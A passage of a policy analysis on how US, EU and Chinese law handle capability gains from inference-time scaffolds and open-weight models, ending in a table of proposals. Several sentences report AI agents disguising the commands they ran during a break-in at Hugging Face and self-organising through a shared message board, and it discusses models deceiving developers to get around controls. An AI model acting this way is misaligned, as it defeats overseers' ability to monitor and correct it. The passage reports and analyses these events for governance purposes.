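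The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin only in 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million fine is at most 0.6% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue.

### Federal testing and Chinese open models

The federal government chose a capability test instead of a compute threshold. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30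 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

This approach could in principle account for inference-time techniques, because a tester can give the model a good scaffold and a large token budget. Outsiders can't tell whether the testers do, since the process is classified. The order also states that this section does not authorise a requirement to get a licence before releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its separate export powers against Anthropic.

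Officials presented the testing framework to companies on 4 August. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies the framework would not apply to their Chinese rivals' open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes a broader exemption for open-weight models in general. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the meetings could check them against the framework, which the White House still had not published on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

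The exemption has a limited effect. The programme is voluntary, so Chinese companies could have ignored it anyway, and the government can download and test their models after release. But the government loses the chance of a warning while the developer can still hold the weights back.

The government also has little capacity to test models. CAISI, which had measured the gap between open and closed models, is now called CAISSI. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding.

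### Export rules and China

American export controls generally don't apply to software or technology that someone has published without restrictions. The Biden administration followed this principle in January 2025, when it created a control on the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries, but not to publish them openly. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

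In summer 2026, some officials suggested new export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models*. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes the weights, but only if they are applied at the right points. The most obvious point is the supply of chips, since running a lot of inference requires a lot of computing power.

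China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They have no training-compute threshold, and they exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. They therefore target chatbots and similar services more than the publication of weights. The draft export controls that Beijing announced in October would address open release more directly, but they are not binding while in draft.

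### A small firm with a powerful scaffold

Suppose a firm with 12 employees downloads DeepSeek-V3.2 and writes a scaffold that searches over many plans, using 1,000 times the usual inference compute on each task. At the exchange rates in the table, the system could perform like a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 to 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP, if the gains don't level off first. On that estimate, it would match models above every threshold in force.

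The firm would have none of the duties attached to those thresholds. In the EU, this is because the downloaded model is below 10^25 FLOP and the firm hasn't modified it. The Commission could designate the model because of its capabilities, but the duties would then fall on DeepSeek, which didn't write the scaffold and doesn't control the firm's copy. Some of the Act's other rules might apply to the finished product, depending on what customers use it for.

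In the United States, the firm isn't a frontier developer because it hasn't trained a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says New York's law doesn't cover companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them.

The result would probably be the same if the firm fine-tuned a published model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California counts the original training run towards the model's total, so the fine-tuned version might well be a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and the firm used only a tiny part of the total. Even if a court ruled that the firm was a frontier developer, a firm this small would avoid the duties that depend on revenue.

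Other laws apply once something goes wrong. It is already a crime for the firm or a customer to use the system to break into computers, and the June executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritize such cases. Gomes adds that companies that deploy modified models can be liable under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive lets people claim for injuries and damaged property, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it might not cover the firm's scaffold if the firm published it as a hobby project.

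The law therefore doesn't require anyone to test the scaffold before the firm uses or publishes it. This is reasonable for most scaffolds, which are used to write reports or fix software, and requiring tests for every one would burden small developers most. The lack of a requirement matters for the few scaffolds that greatly improve a model's ability to attack computer networks, and current law provides no way to identify those in advance.

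### A provider that keeps a technique to itself

Suppose a frontier provider with billions in revenue invents a much better search method and uses it only for its own research. The provider is above every threshold, so it is already subject to oversight, but most of its legal duties begin when it releases something.

Ord explains that the EU's threshold triggers oversight only when a company places a model on the European market. If the provider used the method to generate training data, that inference would count towards the next model's training compute, but the EU would have no oversight of that model unless the provider released it. The American testing programme has a similar limit, because companies join voluntarily and the 30 days of access come before a planned release.

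California's law goes further by requiring large frontier developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any such assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

The new search method could still go unnoticed for some time. The company doesn't have to publish a new report, because it hasn't made anything available to a third party. Even if it had, a scaffold that leaves the weights unchanged may not count as a substantial modification. The company writes its own framework for which capabilities to test, so whether it retests an old model with a new technique is largely up to the company. The public won't see the quarterly summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.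 An employee who is worried about the method can report it and has some legal protection against retaliation.

Incident reporting fills only part of the gap. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident involves death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported injuries and its reported costs were far below $1 billion, so it would probably have counted only as deception, and then only if the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR found that some agents had disguised the commands they ran, but lawyers could dispute whether that was enough.

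The providers have also made voluntary promises about internal use. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls on them to monitor models during training as well as after release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The state can't fine a company that misses these dates.

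Illinois will require audits from 2028, and companies' frameworks there must also cover internal use, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The auditor will check whether a company complies with the law's framework requirements, which leave much of the detail to the company. If a company's framework doesn't call for retesting when someone finds a better way to use an old model, the company could pass the audit without telling anyone about the new method.

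## Which policies follow from each view?

The gaps in current law matter more or less depending on who gains from inference-time techniques. Governments can regulate a few frontier providers if the gains stay with those companies, but if the gains spread to anyone with a downloaded model, governments have to target cloud companies, scaffold builders, or the other things an attacker needs.

### What model testing assumes

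Goemans and colleagues argue that most AI safety work happens at the level of the model. The developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and adds safeguards to match. This works only if the developer can find out what people will be able to do with the model.

The researchers use the term "non-model gain" for any improvement that comes from outside pre-training and standard post-training. An inference gain comes from using more compute when the model runs, and a systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning for a narrow task. An asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data on software flaws. Asset gains could be very large. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data was worth as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training. But only the few organisations that hold such assets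 can get these gains. Later gains may come from robot bodies, models that keep learning after release, and interactions among many AI systems.

Goemans and colleagues also claim that governing models depends largely on closed models keeping a lead over open-weight ones. Suppose an attack needs an ability score of 100, the best closed model scores 105, and the best open-weight model scores 90. Safeguards on the closed model then prevent the attack. If a new scaffold adds 12 points to both, the closed model is still 15 points ahead, but an attacker can use the open-weight model at 102 and avoid the safeguards. Keeping the same lead is therefore not enough unless open-weight models also stay below the level the attack needs.

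One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a scaffold can do. Google's Big Sleep, the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw, ran on a model at or near the frontier. The ARC-AGI-3 results also support this objection, because replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra raised the score more than changing the harness did. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can do serious harm as widely available systems improve, even if the strongest systems stay at the frontier. They would keep model testing and add to it.

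Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind. Google sells closed models and rents out chips. The researchers' proposals would shift some responsibility from model developers like Google to other companies, but would also give Google new duties as a cloud company.

### Testing at the highest budget

If most gains reach users through a few providers' services, those providers can report how much inference they offer and test their models at that level. *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, proposes three such rules as additions to the EU's Code of Practice.

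A provider would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one request, and auditors could check that figure against signed specifications and logs. The provider would test for dangerous abilities at that budget. In high-risk uses, it would also keep full reasoning traces for auditors and disclose any training methods or hidden reasoning that make the traces less reliable.

Testing at a high budget need not cost a frontier provider much. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's cyber study would cost $3,550 per model at the average of about $10 per attempt, or $21,300 at $60 per attempt. But the models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so a provider that sells larger budgets would have to test beyond that limit.

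The declaration has a loophole because it covers one request at a time. If the limit is 100,000 tokens per request, an agent that makes 500 requests can use 50 million tokens on one task. Caparelli Piochi points out that agents may make hundreds of calls per task. A useful declaration would have to cover the whole task, but when a customer runs the scaffold, the provider can't always tell which requests belong to the same task.

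Open-weight models are harder to cover because their users set the budget. Caparelli Piochi would instead have the developers of these models disclose the relevant information in the model card. The proposal doesn't cover gains from distillation, and keeping the traces helps only if the written reasoning reflects what the model computed.

Goemans and colleagues suggest a standard that could work for both kinds of model. The developer would ask what someone with a given amount of money and time could get from a model, rather than the most it could ever do. It might test separately for a criminal with $1,000 and a government with $10 million. After release, the developer would watch leaderboards and code-sharing sites, and retest the model when someone found a better technique. For an open-weight model, the developer could then only warn people.

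Developers could also try to forecast improvements before anyone finds them. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is more promising for extra inference, which follows fairly regular trends, than for scaffolds. They concede that developers can't yet rely on forecasts for important safety decisions.

### Oversight of companies

A provider that keeps a new technique for its own research may never release anything that would trigger a test. Entity governance, as Goemans and colleagues call it, covers this case by regulating how the company makes decisions. Rules could require the company to conduct a review before staff use a powerful new scaffold and to give employees a way to report concerns. A stricter version would make companies register or get permission to operate.

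Some members of Congress want outside auditors to check these decisions. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill covering companies that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), auditors would visit every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. The draft would also provide $300 million over three years for the government's AI testing centre, about ten times what the centre now gets per year.

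The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was rewriting in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would add disclosure and audit requirements when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These could apply to a provider that repeatedly amplifies and distils its own model in secret. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, but Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and may not need his support.

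A rule for companies can still miss relevant incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. The bill covers systems that the company offers to others, that cost more than $100 million to train, and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it, although the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in.

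Goemans and colleagues also concede that company oversight does little about open-weight models and scattered developers, that it can turn into paperwork, and that licensing can protect established companies from competition. The largest providers therefore have a commercial reason to accept rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford to follow.

### Access for outsiders and a research commons

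If the gains stay with providers, outsiders need access to the providers' models to study them. Cybersecurity Dive reports on a bill that would require AI companies to give open-source developers access to advanced models that can find and fix software flaws. Such access would help defenders, but it wouldn't necessarily let researchers see reasoning traces or test new techniques.

A guarantee of access for researchers would also have to cover changes to the service. Anthropic's hidden limit in Fable 5 could have spoiled an experiment without the researcher knowing, and the Commerce Department's order cut off everyone. In June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that such sudden shutdowns would harm both the American companies and the economies that build on American AI, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A law could require providers to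 give notice before they change a model, and it could let an independent body choose which researchers get access. Providers would object that wider access to reasoning traces makes distillation easier.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes a research commons: a shared institution with its own computing power, staff and access to the strongest models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it. He argues that safety depends on correcting errors, which requires many researchers who can challenge one another's work. He also argues that a few private companies shouldn't decide who may work at the frontier.

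Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the largest laboratories' budgets. This matters less for inference-time techniques than for training. Testing ten versions of a technique would cost $134,000 by the earlier estimate, so $100 million a year would pay for nearly 750 such experiments. It wouldn't pay for a new frontier model, which Konwinski says costs billions of dollars.

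The commons would need to contain its agents as carefully as any provider. It would also have to decide which techniques to publish, and providers could use whatever it published. Konwinski co-founded the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, which would benefit if frontier research were open to more companies.

### Checks by cloud companies

If the gains spread, many users will still rent the chips they need. Goemans and colleagues describe three checks that cloud companies could make: verifying customers' identities, scanning some of their work for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual patterns of computing.

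The researchers think these checks work best together. Combining them can remove most false alarms while still catching most attacks. Suppose a cloud company runs 10 million jobs a month, 100 of which are attacks, and its software flags 90% of the attacks and 0.1% of the other jobs. The company gets 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If it inspects only the jobs that a second, independent signal also flags, and that signal flags 90% of attacks and 1% of other jobs, it is left with 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones.

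A security researcher looking for flaws may trigger both signals, so Goemans and colleagues would make an exception when the work fits a verified user's legitimate purpose.

Heavy use alone is a poor sign of misuse. An attacker who makes ten attempts with 50 million tokens each uses 500 million tokens. A researcher who tests ten versions of a technique on 500 problems, at 6.4 million tokens per problem, uses 32 billion. A monitor based only on total tokens would flag the researcher long before the attacker.

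Identity checks are also harder for inference than for training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that training checks usually involve large customers with long jobs, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small, often automated requests. Customers who rent bare chips may also encrypt their work, and reading it without exposing private data could require better technology. Cloud companies would have to pay for the checks and might lose customers who want privacy. The checks could not cover models that people run on their own computers.

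### Duties on scaffold builders and other defences

Goemans and colleagues would give safety duties to builders whose systems are much more capable than the underlying model, especially in programming, AI research and cybersecurity. Such a builder would test its system and add safeguards, as model developers do now. The model's developer would explain to the builder what it had tested. Most scaffolds don't advance the frontier, so most builders would have no new duties.

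The researchers concede that it is hard to find the few relevant builders among so many. A rule based on measured improvement would also require builders to run the test to learn whether the rule applied to them, and a small firm may have no access to private cyber tests. A regulator could start with systems sold for cybersecurity work and give their builders access to a public testing centre. But the rule would not stop someone from copying a published recipe and using it privately.

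Other measures apply to the agents themselves. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving agents identifiers, limiting what they can access, and testing groups of agents for behaviour that tests of a single agent would miss. Group tests are needed because agents can organise themselves, as OpenAI's did through a shared message board. Attackers could leave identifiers off their own agents, but websites could refuse to serve agents without identifiers.

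Some defences don't depend on knowing which model or technique an attacker used. A company that makes DNA to order can check customers and the sequences they request before sending the material. This screening blocks one route to a biological weapon, whether the instructions came from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. The US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with strong screening, but a buyer without federal funding may find a supplier that doesn't screen. In cybersecurity, the equivalent defence is to find and fix flaws before attackers use them.

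Critics could object that many of these measures are premature, and that spreading effort over so many would produce an inefficient patchwork. Goemans and colleagues accept that some may prove impossible, but argue that governments should prepare before model testing has clearly failed. Their argument supports running trials, especially of cloud checks, but only weakly supports imposing these measures on every company now.

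### What could be built now?

Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern AI during use, covering monitoring, verification and enforcement. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the necessary technology in a commercial product. The other five would take longer. On Ansari's scale, a method that needs further integration is two to three years away, and one with missing research components is five to ten years away.

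These ratings cover whether the technology exists, not whether it is secure enough for a regulator to rely on. Ansari based them on documents from four vendors, and a second person independently rated seven of the methods. They agreed on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two.

The method also has to work against people who want to avoid it. Ansari found that the available methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, but controls on the platform that runs it can survive.

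The measures that are ready now work best if the gains from new inference-time techniques stay with providers. Anthropic already screens requests with classifiers and stores those requests for 30 days, and OpenAI already sets the effort levels it would have to declare. If the gains spread to private machines, these measures will cover a shrinking share of use, and defences such as DNA screening will become more important.

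### The open letter and Amodei's reply

The political dispute of 2026 was mostly about Chinese models. After reports that US officials might ban American companies from using them, a group of companies responded with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which NVIDIA published on 24 July. That version has 25 signatories. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared training data and tests, and avoid early restrictions on open models. They also wanted the law to protect ordinary distillation while targeting unlawful copying from closed models.

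Most of the signatories would gain from this. NVIDIA and Dell sell hardware for running open models, Microsoft sells cloud computing, and Meta and Mistral publish open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would otherwise pay more to frontier providers. Still, the signatories acknowledged that modified copies are hard to trace.

Dario Amodei's reply on Anthropic's website also opposes a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and points out that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, whether or not that government publishes the weights. Instead of a ban, he makes three requests.

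First, he wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to block smuggling. This assumes that computing power decides who leads. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to GPT-5 with much less training compute, but months later. Chip limits may therefore be better at keeping Chinese developers from overtaking American ones than at keeping them from following closely. They would do little to stop an attacker who needs only one rented server for an afternoon.

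NVIDIA would lose sales under this policy. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. On 16 November, the department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad.

Second, Amodei wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which he says brings Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. He agrees with the letter that the law should target the abuse. That abuse is hard to define because s1, a small research project, also trained on a closed model's reasoning. Stronger enforcement could slow future open-weight models, but it would not affect copies people already have.

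Third, he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, with exemptions for weaker models from start-ups and universities. Tests at release can miss the effects of techniques developed later, so an open-weight model would need a larger margin of safety than a closed one.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate to prevent biological attacks. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports a small sign of agreement. On 23 July, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the US and China, endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance". However, their joint statement does not oblige any developer to submit to tests.

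All three requests could help Anthropic commercially. The first two would slow competitors, and the third would add costs that a large company can bear more easily than a small one. But Amodei's opposition to a ban goes against that interest because, as he acknowledges, a ban would protect American providers from cheap competition.

### A supply of American open-weight models

Several proposals would reduce the need for Chinese models by increasing the supply of American ones. They matter most if the gains from new inference-time techniques spread, because people need a strong base model to make much use of a freely available technique. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the government should make safer open-weight models a national priority.

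The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is the mildest version. Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced it on 27 August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152 (119th)*), and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*). The Commerce Department would look for barriers to the use of American open models and publish comparisons of their cost, performance and risks with those of models from foreign adversaries. American developers of open models would get free promotion. But better information won't lead to a strong open model if no American company wants to publish one.

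The Manhattan Institute proposes offering frontier providers antitrust protection if they publish open-weight models. Providers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, including theft and distillation. A provider that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. Developers could then plan around American releases, and competition among hosting companies would keep prices low.

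The institute concedes that few models would be suitable. A model has to be strong enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to publish, and its release can't threaten the provider's intellectual property. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by four to eight months, so a year-old American model would probably be too weak. A provider would still be selling a four-month-old model, so it might give up the antitrust protection rather than give the model away.

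Under this exchange, providers would gain legal protection, while hosting companies and start-ups would gain free models. But providers that cooperate on security might also coordinate on prices or on excluding rivals, so the protection would have to be narrow. A released model could also pass its tests and become dangerous later with a better scaffold.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete at the price and performance customers want. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the committees recommend a national initiative with public computing power, shared testing and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Such access would amount to authorised distillation. It could produce a strong open model without fraud, but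 the frontier providers would be helping to train their competitors and would probably want payment.

### Could a government enforce a ban?

The same report calls for a limited ban on Chinese AI models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the ban would cover government systems, work on federal contracts and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The government could enforce much of this through its purchases and contracts, and it has already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies.

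Some evidence supports caution in sensitive systems. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 CAISI evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so open weights alone don't explain the weakness. The institute says there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state.

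Compliance with even a limited ban would be hard to check, because much of the existing use is difficult to track, according to the House committees. For example, Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A contractor could use such a product without knowing where the base model came from.

The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises further problems for a general ban. It is unclear how the law would treat a Chinese model that an American company runs on its own servers, one that an American start-up has improved, or one hosted in Europe. The government could order large companies, hosts and download sites to stop offering the models, but it could not find every private copy, and the people most determined to misuse one would have the most reason to hide it.

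A ban on publishing American weights would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that restrictions would harm innovation and liberty more than open models now harm security.

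A general ban would mainly harm legitimate users. The Atlantic Council cites a survey by Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Y Combinator invests in such companies, so it has an interest in the result. A ban would also bring customers to American providers of closed models and give the few companies that control the frontier more power over everyone else.

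### Proposals and premises

The table rates each proposal by whether it would reduce misuse or the concentration of power if each view is right. A "yes" in the last column marks a proposal worth pursuing under both views.

| Proposal | If providers keep the gains | If the gains spread | Holds under both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring and testing the highest budget on offer | Useful | Weak, because users set their own budgets | No |
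| Mandatory tests before release, open and closed | Useful | Useful, but can miss later techniques | Yes |
| Retesting when someone finds a better technique | Useful, since the owner can change safeguards | Useful mainly as a warning | Yes |
| Oversight and audits of companies | Useful, if they cover internal use | Misses small and scattered developers | No |
| Guaranteed access to closed models | Useful | Less necessary | No |
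| Research commons | Gives outsiders computing power and access | Supports more outside research | Yes |
| Checks by cloud companies | Adds little to providers' own checks | Useful for rented chips, not private machines | No |
| Duties on builders of strong scaffolds | Few outside builders to cover | Useful, if regulators can find the builders | No |
| Limits, identifiers and group tests for agents | Useful | Useful where websites or hosts enforce them | Yes |
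| DNA screening and faster software repairs | Useful | Useful | Yes |
| Limits on chip sales to China | Useful for keeping a lead | Weak against small-scale misuse | No |
| Action against industrial-scale distillation | Useful for keeping a lead | Slows new models, not existing copies | No |
| Antitrust protection for scheduled open releases | Limited, because the newest models stay closed | Useful, if the released models are strong and safe | No |
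| General ban on Chinese open-weight models | Increases providers' power | Misses private copies | No |
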